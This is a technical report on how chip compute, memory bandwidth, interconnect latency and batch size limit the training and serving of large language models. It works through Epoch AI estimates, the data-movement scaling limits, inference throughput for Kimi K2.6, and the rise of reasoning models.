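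Growth in compute has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was around sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and the 3.3-fold average includes that rush. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July. The 2023 rate also looks unusual compared with the longer-term trend, as Epoch AI estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

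### What a dollar buys

A growing stock is weak evidence of falling costs, because buyers can double it by spending twice as much. The argument for smooth progress depends on how much performance each dollar buys, and there are several estimates of this for arithmetic. The newest, from Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. From 2023 to 2025 this ratio grew 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch multiplied each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so a switch from 16 bits to 8 does not by itself count as progress.

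That is faster than the doubling every two and a half years that Epoch gives since the early 2010s. But this figure covers only twelve quarters, and most of the gain came late, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include a large profit margin.

For memory bandwidth per dollar, the evidence is much weaker. One difficulty is that nobody buys an accelerator's bandwidth separately. The buyer pays one price for the whole package, so bandwidth per dollar can only mean the chip's bandwidth divided by that price. It follows that

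bandwidth per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar ÷ ridge point

and its growth can be worked out from trends that Epoch has already estimated. In the 2023 study, 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years while the ridge point doubled about every 5.2. Bandwidth per dollar would then have doubled roughly every three and a half years. The uncertainty in price-performance alone stretches that to anything from about two years to more than six. The samples don't match either, as Epoch had prices for only 33 of its 47 accelerators, and the best value among them was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

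Prices of data-centre chips suggest slower progress. The figures below use the estimated prices in Epoch AI's sales data, without adjusting for inflation.

| Chip | Estimated price | 16-bit arithmetic per $1,000 (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 26 | 167 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 40 | 134 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 59 | 216 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic per dollar rose 2.3-fold and bandwidth per dollar only 1.3-fold. The first B200 sales came about four years after the launch of the 80-gigabyte A100, so the annual growth rates are around 23 and 7 per cent. Bandwidth per dollar fell from the A100 to the H100 before it recovered. A buyer who switched to H100s for a memory-limited job therefore got less bandwidth for the same money, even though arithmetic per dollar, the usual measure of price-performance, had risen by half.

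Small changes in the prices would change these numbers considerably. Epoch AI assumes a price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 in its own price-performance study, which lowers the chip's bandwidth per $1,000 to 112 gigabytes per second. An H200 at $25,000 would reach 192, but the sales data don't include a separate price for it, and it probably cost more than an H100. Better price data will be hard to get. Specifications for the more than 180 accelerators in Epoch AI's database come from datasheets, but many release prices come from news reports and price archives, and some are missing.

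The trend may also have changed since the B200 came out. HBM prices jumped in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory had already grown from 52 to 63 per cent of chip designers' component spending. If designers pass the higher prices on to buyers, the next generation could offer more bandwidth per chip but no more per dollar.

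## What limits training

Slow growth in memory bandwidth has done little harm to training so far, because a training batch for a large language model contains millions of tokens, far more than the H100's crossover batch of about 295. Training also takes more arithmetic per token than inference, about six operations per weight instead of two. The forward pass is the same calculation as inference and takes two operations. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two more, one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, which adds the other four.

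Arithmetic can still limit training when thousands of chips share each batch. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, trained on 4,096 GPUs with about four million tokens per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each GPU multiplied a 12,288 by 6,144 piece of a weight matrix by about 2,048 tokens at a time. On an A100, the arithmetic for this takes about a millisecond, while the memory traffic takes only 0.11 milliseconds.

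Problems arise when a run needs many more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article to the paper, explains that developers rarely let a run last more than six months, because its hardware or software might be obsolete by the end. A larger run therefore needs more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication.

A matrix multiplication is like a block whose sides are the two dimensions of the weight matrix and the number of tokens. The arithmetic grows with the block's volume, and the data going in and out grows with its surface area. If a developer halves all three sides and gives the eight smaller blocks to eight chips, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so traffic per operation doubles, both between a chip and its memory and between chips.

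### Four ways to divide a run

With data parallelism, the developer makes several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one part of the batch. Before the weights change, the replicas have to add up their gradients and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. Each chip receives about two numbers for every weight it holds, however many replicas there are, so adding replicas reduces its arithmetic per step but hardly changes its traffic.

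Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every weight matrix, as in the Llama inference example, so the chips must combine partial sums after every one or two matrix multiplications. It needs more frequent communication than any other form of parallelism, so developers usually keep it inside a scale-up group.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few consecutive layers. A stage sends its results only to the next stage, so there is little traffic, but the later stages have nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. If the whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, each stage would be idle seven eighths of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches,

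idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

so 32 microbatches reduce the idle time of eight stages to 18 per cent. Newer schedules can remove it completely. No other stage is waiting for the gradients of a stage's own weights, so the stage can compute them at moments when it would otherwise be idle. This takes about twice the memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches. Small microbatches have a cost too, because the chip normally has to read its weights again for each one.

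Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's intermediate results travel to the chip that holds the expert selected for that token.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the traffic for each form. In the table, W is the number of weights, B the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers, d and f the two dimensions of a layer's weight matrices, and N the number of parts the developer divides the work into.

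| Form | What the developer divides | What the chips send | Numbers sent per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the batch | gradients, once per step | 2W(N − 1) |
| Tensor | each weight matrix | partial sums, several times per layer | about 8BL√(dfN) for large N |
| Pipeline | the sequence of layers | results at stage boundaries | 2Bd(N − 1) |
| Expert | the experts in each layer | results for each token, between layers | 2Bd(L − 1)(N − 1)/N |

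A developer can reduce traffic by dividing the work in several ways at once, because the size of the cluster is the product of the four values of N, while the traffic is only the sum of the four rows. The Falcon run, for example, combined 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

### Gradient exchange on 16,384 chips

Suppose a developer trains Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s with 16.8 million tokens per batch, roughly as Meta did. With 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, each replica of the model uses 128 chips, so the cluster holds 128 replicas.

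One training step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million operations, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁹. The cluster would finish them in 2.5 seconds at peak speed, but it needs about six seconds at a more realistic 41 per cent utilisation.

Each chip holds 3.2 billion weights and receives 12.7 gigabytes in the exchange if the gradients are 16-bit numbers. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for an H100 server, each chip can receive 50 gigabytes per second from outside the server, so the exchange takes a quarter of a second. That is a tenth of the time the arithmetic takes at peak speed, and much of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass.

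Suppose the developer adds replicas until the cluster has sixteen times as many chips, with the same batch. The arithmetic falls to 0.16 seconds at peak, but the exchange still takes 0.25 seconds, so even with perfect overlap the cluster is only about ten times as fast as before. Each replica also has only 8,192 tokens per step. Keeping 16 pipeline stages busy takes at least 31 microbatches, so each would contain at most about 264 tokens. That is below the H100's crossover batch, so memory bandwidth starts to matter as well.

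The point at which the exchange takes as long as the arithmetic has a simple formula. If a chip holds n weights and its replica processes T tokens, the arithmetic takes 6nT/P seconds at P operations per second. The exchange takes 4n/S seconds over a link of S bytes per second. The two are equal when

T = 2P / (3S)

On these H100s, each replica needs at least about 13,200 tokens per batch to keep the links from becoming the limit, whatever the size of the model. A batch of 16.8 million tokens can therefore be split across up to around 1,270 replicas.

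Meta took its own measurements well below that point. When it doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch size the same, utilisation fell only from 43 to 41 per cent, according to its 2024 technical report on Llama 3.

### How large a batch is worth having

Enlarging the batch along with the cluster is an easy way to restore the old ratio of arithmetic to traffic. In the example, this would take sixteen times as many tokens per batch. But a larger batch helps only if the model learns correspondingly more from each step.

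The gradient from one batch is an estimate, and more tokens make it less noisy. Once the estimate is good enough, extra tokens are mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018:

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / B)

Well below the critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement per step, so one large step can replace two small ones. At the critical batch size, a step gives half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from there gives only a third more improvement for twice the arithmetic.

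The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because a model whose predictions are already close to the true distribution of text needs more examples to reveal its remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this argument and from published scaling laws that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. A run with a thousand times more compute could then use a batch only about three times as large.

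### The limits near 1e28 and 1e31

Their forecast combines this slow growth with the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard rule for training dense models. Under this rule, training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of compute. Training compute is then 6 × W × 20W, or 120W², where W is the number of weights. A model with ten times the weights therefore needs a hundred times the compute and, if the run is limited to three months, a hundred times as many chips of the same kind.

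With a hundred times as many chips, each step has only about 22 times as much work, because the work is proportional to the weights times the batch, and the weights grow about tenfold while the batch grows about 2.2-fold. Some of the added work is in extra layers, which have to run one after another. In the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study, the number of layers rose roughly with the 0.27th power of the number of weights. Each chip's piece of the work therefore keeps shrinking, until moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

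To find where efficient scaling ends, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run. It accounts for memory bandwidth at several levels inside the chip, link bandwidth, latency and pipeline idle time. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models and three-month runs, this happens at about 2e28 FLOP on H100s in eight-chip servers, and at 3e28 on A100s. The H100 reaches its limit at a smaller scale because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and links did.

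A three-month training run of 2e28 FLOP would need about 2.6 million H100s at peak speed, and more than six million at 40 per cent utilisation.

The simulator also gives results for better hardware:

| Change to the H100 cluster | End of efficient scaling, dense models |
|---|---|
| None | 2e28 FLOP |
| All latencies divided by ten | 1e29 |
| NVLink bandwidth between all chips | 4e29 |
| Both | 5e31 |
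| Unlimited network bandwidth, and latencies divided by ten | 9e31 |

Increasing bandwidth alone or shortening delays alone extends the range by a factor of 5 to 20, while doing both extends it more than a thousandfold. According to the paper's summary, the limit with today's best networks is around 1e30 FLOP. A run that large would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, so developers would probably run out of money first.

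Adding chips past these points still helps when bandwidth is the limit. Utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. Latency is a harder limit, because extra chips cannot shorten a chain of operations that must happen in order.

Epoch AI calculates this "latency wall" for a model with 120 layers. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so each training step has at least 480 that must run in sequence. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the message between chips, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and at most 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. With four million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model of roughly 370 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight, which takes about 2e31 FLOP.

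The paper's abstract gives 1e28 and 1e31, while the body of the paper and the companion article give 2e28 and 2e31. These are the same results, rounded to a power of ten in the abstract.

That factor is small compared with the other uncertainties. The latency limit varies with the square of the batch size and inversely with the squares of the number of layers and the delay, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their simple formulas only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They also leave out chip failures and assume that tokens spread evenly over the experts, and both simplifications make the results optimistic.

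The limits could be much higher if the critical batch size grows faster than the baseline assumes. A 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, fitted a batch size that grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. This gives about 106 million tokens per batch for a run of 2e28 FLOP, compared with 27 million in the baseline. Epoch AI finds that this change alone moves the point at which utilisation falls from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP. With a still steeper rule from DeepSeek, efficient scaling continues until 3e33 FLOP, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that "rather optimistic", partly because many of the models behind the rule were trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends. Their forecast therefore depends at least as much on how neural networks learn as on chips, and there was little published research on how the critical batch size scales when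 they wrote it.

### The largest runs since 2024

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in November 2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2e28 FLOP in around three years, at the historical growth rate of four to five times a year. But that 400-fold increase would take about four years at that rate. The hundredfold increase in the paper's abstract would take about three.

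Growth has roughly kept to the trend. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 1e27 operations to train. That is about twenty times the 2024 record and a twentieth of 2e28. If growth continues at the same rate, the largest run will reach 2e28 in the second half of 2028.

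Individual developers have not followed the trend so closely. Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

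No known run has therefore come close enough to test the main prediction. OpenAI's largest run so far, Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AI companies disclose little about how they train, and the compute estimate for Astra is poor evidence about utilisation because outsiders often have to assume a utilisation to make such an estimate. Shafiq and Biewer give a utilisation of 35 to 50 per cent for well-tuned work, which is at least in line with Meta's figures, and neither source suggests a collapse in utilisation.

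The hardware has also changed since the forecast, whose baseline assumed NVLink groups of eight GPUs. Astra trained on Nvidia systems that join 72, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Larger groups allow much more tensor parallelism before its traffic has to use the slower network. Efficient scaling should then end somewhere between the baseline's 2e28 and the 4e29 of a cluster with NVLink between all chips, though faster arithmetic on the newer GPUs cancels some of the gain.

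OpenAI's next planned cluster will be too small to settle the question. PC Gamer reports plans for 400,000 GPUs. If each ran at 40 per cent of the B200's peak 16-bit speed for three months, together they would do 2.8e27 FLOP, a seventh of the baseline limit. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin may be a better test. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects it to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At Bhatia's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, three months of that capacity would be 1.4e28 FLOP.

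### Training across several sites

Single data centres may not grow fast enough to hold the largest training runs. The computing capacity of the largest one has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer runs can make up some of the difference, and have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI thinks developers might build larger clusters sooner or spread a run over several clusters.

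Data parallelism suits long distances best, because it adds the network delay about twice per step, while tensor parallelism adds it several times per layer. Bandwidth is a harder problem than delay. If two sites each held half of the replicas in the Llama example, each would have to send 810 gigabytes of gradients to the other at every step. Doing this in a six-second step would require a connection of more than a terabit per second in each direction.

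Low-communication methods avoid most of this traffic by synchronising the copies of the model less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. In the original experiments, eight workers matched ordinary synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. With an exchange every 500 steps, the two sites in the example would need about two gigabits per second on average.

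Those experiments used models of at most 400 million weights, about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3 405B. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in parts while training continues and uses fewer bits per number when sending them. It was tested on models with billions of weights, which are still far smaller than the largest models.

DiLoCo saves bandwidth, but it does not shorten the sequence of layers each token must pass through. It reduces the number of consecutive steps only if the sites together can make good use of a larger batch than ordinary training can. Zachary Charles and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best batch size is larger with DiLoCo. If that also holds for the largest models, the 2e31 limit would rise, because Epoch AI derived it for ordinary training, in which all chips use the same weights at every step.

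## What limits text generation

Chips process millions of tokens at once during training, but only one new token per user at each step of decode. How long each step takes determines how quickly a user's answer appears and, together with the number of users in the batch, how much text the chips produce in total.

### The time for one step

For a batch of B requests,

step time = max(B × A / P, (W + B × K) / M) + D

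The first term in the brackets is the arithmetic time. A is the number of operations for one new token, including attention to all earlier tokens, and P is the combined arithmetic speed of the chips that share the model. The second term is the memory time. W is the bytes of weights that the chips read in a step, K is the size of one request's KV cache, and M is the chips' combined memory bandwidth. D is the delay that overlaps with neither arithmetic nor memory reads. Davies and colleagues calculate D as the delay of one exchange between chips times the number of exchanges, plus a small delay for each pipeline stage. D can also include software overhead.

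Each user gets 1/(step time) tokens per second, and the system as a whole produces B/(step time).

If reading a request's K bytes takes longer than performing its A operations, memory bandwidth remains the limit at any batch size. This happens with Llama 3 405B at long contexts.

### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-GPU rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active per token, running on Nvidia's GB200 rack. In each request, the user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

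The weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and the rack reads them in 0.87 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second. Reading them at every one of an answer's 1,000 steps takes 868 milliseconds, which all the users in the batch share. Each user's cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, and reading it adds 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer.

The article puts the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another. It labels the 0.3 as the time for a single step, but that must be a mistake, because the active weights need 64 billion operations per token, which take this rack only about 0.00009 milliseconds.

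With either value, decode on its own never reaches the arithmetic limit, because 868 + 0.5B is larger than 0.3B or 0.5B for any B. The crossover that Epoch AI reports, near 870 requests, comes from prefill. Reading the prompt takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request and hardly any memory time. A technique called chunked prefill lets servers mix pieces of new prompts into other users' decode steps, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The time for the batch is then the larger of the two phases' combined arithmetic time and their combined memory time.

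| | With 0.5 ms of decode arithmetic | With 0.3 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic time for the batch | 1.5B ms | 1.3B ms |
| Memory time for the batch | 869 + 0.5B ms | 869 + 0.5B ms |
| Crossover | about 870 requests | about 1,090 requests |
| Highest output of the rack | 667,000 tokens/s | 769,000 tokens/s |

The second column is probably more accurate. Epoch AI derives the 0.3 from the model's design, but the 0.5 appears without explanation in the combined formula, next to the same figure for memory.

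Arithmetic becomes the limit at much smaller batches when prompts are long and the rack has to read them from scratch. In prefill, the model compares each input token with all the earlier ones, so attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, while cache reads grow only in proportion to it. With 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at only 130 requests, while the simple formula with the 0.3-millisecond figure gives about 200. Epoch AI's number also includes a correction for attention, which servers cannot merge as easily into other users' steps.

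### From the formula to real servers

These times assume that chips run at their peak speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX collection. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. The uncorrected predictions were too optimistic by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

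Epoch AI's formula has no term for interconnect bandwidth, so the time GPUs spend sending each other intermediate results lowers the fitted memory figure of 30 per cent. The largest systems tested were also much smaller than a full rack.

With the fitted values, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds per step instead of 0.87, and the fixed delay is longer than that. In a batch of 100, each user would get about 125 tokens per second, and delay would take up more than 60 per cent of the time. The crossover for 8,000-token prompts rises from about 1,090 requests to several thousand, because memory bandwidth falls further below its peak than arithmetic speed does. Speculative decoding, which gets several tokens from one reading of the weights and cache, would lower the crossover to below a thousand. A crossover batch calculated from a specification sheet is therefore a poor predictor of a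 particular server's performance.

Epoch AI then estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

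Making inputs sixteen times as long cuts output to a fortieth. Much of that drop comes from counting only output tokens. If input tokens are counted too, the total falls from 180 billion to about 65 billion tokens per second, a little under threefold.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the fall is due more to arithmetic than to slow memory. Scaled up to 128,000 input tokens, they give about 90 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, most of it attention during prefill, and about 8 milliseconds of cache reads. Even at the fitted efficiencies, arithmetic takes several times as long. Epoch AI describes long-context requests as "more deeply memory-bound", which is true of decode but, on these figures, not of the whole request.

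This result assumes each request is a single turn, in which the rack processes the whole input from scratch. A coding agent that continues a long session can reuse most of its cache, which removes much of the prefill arithmetic but none of the cache reads. Other models may also handle long inputs more efficiently. Epoch AI has since timed commercial models and found much less quadratic growth in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus than in OpenAI's GPT models. The estimate of 500 million is therefore specific to one model and one pattern of use.

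### Total output and speed for one user

An operator can use the same chips to serve a few people quickly or many people slowly. Davies and colleagues calculate both extremes for Llama 3 405B on their generic chips:

| Chips | Context (tokens) | Lone user (tokens/s) | Memory full: total (tokens/s) | Memory full: each user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,000 | 86 | 17,000 | 43 |
| 8 | 128,000 | 80 | 519 | 43 |
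| 128 | 4,000 | 776 | 337,000 | 28 |
| 128 | 128,000 | 743 | 16,000 | 42 |

With short contexts on eight chips, serving as many users as fit in memory halves the speed for each of them but multiplies total output by about 200. With long contexts, a dozen users' caches fill the memory, so total output rises only six- or sevenfold for the same loss of speed.

The figure of 42 or 43 tokens per second recurs because each chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 96 gigabytes of memory, or about 42 reads a second. Reading the full memory once takes around 20 milliseconds on many generations of HBM, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a recorded lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX. Pope argues that operators tend to settle on steps of about that length. There is no benefit to a longer step that gives the chips time to read the same weights and caches twice.

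The cost of a token is the rent for the chips during one step, divided by the number of users in the batch. Smaller batches make each step faster but split the rent among fewer users. Some coding products offer a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, and Pope attributes this mainly to batch size. A very slow mode would not save much, because each user still needs separate arithmetic and a separate cache, however large the batch.

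Paying customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled the cost and speed of serving various models on H100s and compared the results with the prices and speeds that providers offered. The data fitted best if a token's value to the customer rises with about the cube of its speed. With roughly these preferences, the best way to serve Llama 3.1 405B is on eight GPUs with 58 users, at 61 tokens per second each. For DeepSeek V3, the best batch size is 247, far below the several thousand at which arithmetic would become the limit. An operator may therefore leave arithmetic units idle even when it has plenty of customers, because larger batches would make the service too slow.

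### Why faster memory adds little speed

Spreading a model over more chips speeds up text generation for a single user until slower communication between the chips cancels the gain. Erdil calculates where that point lies for a dense model with short contexts.

Let R be the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. Let H be the number of layers, times the number of exchanges per layer, times the delay of one hop between neighbouring GPUs. When N GPUs share the model, it is best to cut each weight matrix along both dimensions, so each exchange involves only about √N of them. If the GPUs pass data around a ring, then

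time per token = R/N + 2H × (√N − 1)

The first part shrinks as N grows and the second part increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of GPUs and the shortest time:

best N = (R/H)^(2/3)

shortest time = 3 × H^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2H

For large models, the last term is small. Because R is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, the maximum speed grows roughly with the cube root of bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth makes the model only about twice as fast. Epoch AI also highlighted this result in its newsletter.

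Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights is a convenient example. One H100 would need about 42 milliseconds to read the weights. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, H is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula then gives these results:

| Change to the GPUs | Best number of GPUs | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 235 |
| Twice the arithmetic speed | 26 | 235 |
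| Twice the memory bandwidth | 16 | 308 |
| Half the delay per hop | 41 | 362 |

Halving the delay helps more than doubling the bandwidth, and faster arithmetic does not help at all.

This result differs from the earlier Llama 3 405B example, where doubling memory bandwidth almost doubled a lone user's speed. In that example, the operator kept the same eight chips, and exchanges between them took less than one per cent of the step. Here the operator has already added GPUs until another one would add as much delay as it saved in reading time.

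The evidence agrees with the formula fairly well. The Groq chips in Erdil's comparison, which have no HBM, read their on-chip memory at 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil reports that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight types of accelerator in *The xPU-athalon* and found that Groq generated tokens 3.3 times as fast as an H100 on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 but was only 4.4 times as fast on the same model, so something other than memory must limit its speed.

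Golden and colleagues also modelled Llama 3.1 70B at long context. Groq offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use for decode only when they ignored communication between chips. Each Groq chip has 0.23 gigabytes of memory, so the model must be split across hundreds of chips that exchange data.

The minimum delay per exchange is less certain. Erdil's full model uses figures for Nvidia's software, in which each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds and launching a kernel takes another 4. It gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, even with speculative decoding. Davies and colleagues get 776 without speculative decoding. They assume each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, based on the best delays that some specialised hardware has achieved. The chips in the two studies have similar memory bandwidth, so most of the sixfold difference comes from delay.

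The cube-root rule does not apply to long contexts, where the chips have to read large caches as well as the weights. Erdil finds that extra memory bandwidth helps more in this case.

### Whether decode needs more arithmetic

Ma and Patterson of Google conclude that designers of decode hardware should concentrate on memory and interconnect latency instead of arithmetic. They list memory bandwidth as a main bottleneck for conventional decode and for all the newer trends they consider except diffusion, including mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models and long contexts. Diffusion models need more arithmetic because they refine a whole output over several rounds instead of producing it token by token.

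Ma and Patterson say that hardware has developed in the opposite direction. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. AI models don't use 64-bit numbers, but this comparison avoids counting the switch to shorter number formats as a gain in speed. They add that when they wrote, no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference, and operators ran decode on chips whose design suited training.

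Figures in *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report by Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), also support this diagnosis. The report finds that Qwen3 moves about a hundred times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. It also finds that the number of operations per token, relative to the memory a model takes up, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3, largely because of mixture-of-experts designs.

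However, Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose by about 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. Extra bandwidth may therefore not be the cheapest way to get more tokens, even if it would speed up decode.

The main objection to treating memory bandwidth as the limit is that arithmetic can take longer than reading memory when batches are large. In the results for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips, this clearly happens when contexts are short and memory is full. About 12,000 users then share the system, and each gets 28 tokens per second instead of the 42 that memory bandwidth would allow. The arithmetic for each step takes about 34 milliseconds, while reading the memory takes 24. With 128,000 tokens of context, the speed returns to 42 tokens per second and memory bandwidth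 is the limit again.

Pope also expects large services to operate near the arithmetic limit, with 2,000 to 3,000 requests per batch. That range assumes that DeepSeek's model uses one in eight of its experts. The crossover is above 5,000 if it is calculated from the model's ratio of total to active weights, as in the earlier calculation for H100s.

Commercial prices are indirect and mixed evidence. Pope recalls output tokens costing three to five times as much as input tokens, which suggests that arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. But Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, points out that Google charges 50 per cent more for Gemini 3.1 above 200,000 tokens of context, and Pope infers that memory time overtakes arithmetic time at about that length. If so, arithmetic would limit decode for most requests, and output should not cost several times as much as input. Prices also include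 profit margins, so neither inference is strong.

Direct measurements favour Ma and Patterson, at least for small models. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) measured how each kernel used the hardware when Mistral-7B and Granite-8B ran on H100s. As the batch and the contexts grew, the matrix multiplications used the chip more efficiently, but the attention kernels did not, and they eventually used up the memory bandwidth. Total output then levelled off while the arithmetic units were still far from their limit. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found the same pattern in earlier experiments, where memory reads reached their maximum only during attention. It also found that the host processor took up to 30 per cent of the time for one small model at a batch size of 512. Faster memory or arithmetic on the GPU would not reduce the host processor's time.

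The H100s that Recasens and colleagues used had only 1.62 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about half the usual figure, so memory became the limit sooner than it would on most H100s. Both models also have larger caches for their size than models with compressed attention, such as DeepSeek V3. Erdil finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit for models with compressed attention at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, assuming speculative decoding, which spreads each reading of the cache over several tokens. Without that assumption, decode alone never reaches the arithmetic limit in the Kimi calculation, even though Kimi's attention has a similar design. If speculative decoding gave Kimi three tokens per reading, decode alone would reach the arithmetic limit at around 2,000 requests with chips running at peak speed, but not at the efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted.

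Ma and Patterson's advice is therefore sound for fast responses and for long contexts with conventional attention, but too strong for large batches with short contexts or compressed caches. It also applies only to decode. Operators often run prefill, where arithmetic speed matters most, on separate servers, and Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek used ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill. A company can give up some arithmetic speed for better memory in chips it buys only for decode, but chips that run both phases still need plenty of each.

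## Reasoning models and agents since 2024

Until 2024, decode speed mainly affected the cost of serving users and how long they waited. It began to affect answer quality in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer.

### Longer answers

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so a chain of thought gives it more computation for a hard problem than a short answer does. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, the model can also write down an intermediate result and use it later. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to split hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one fails.

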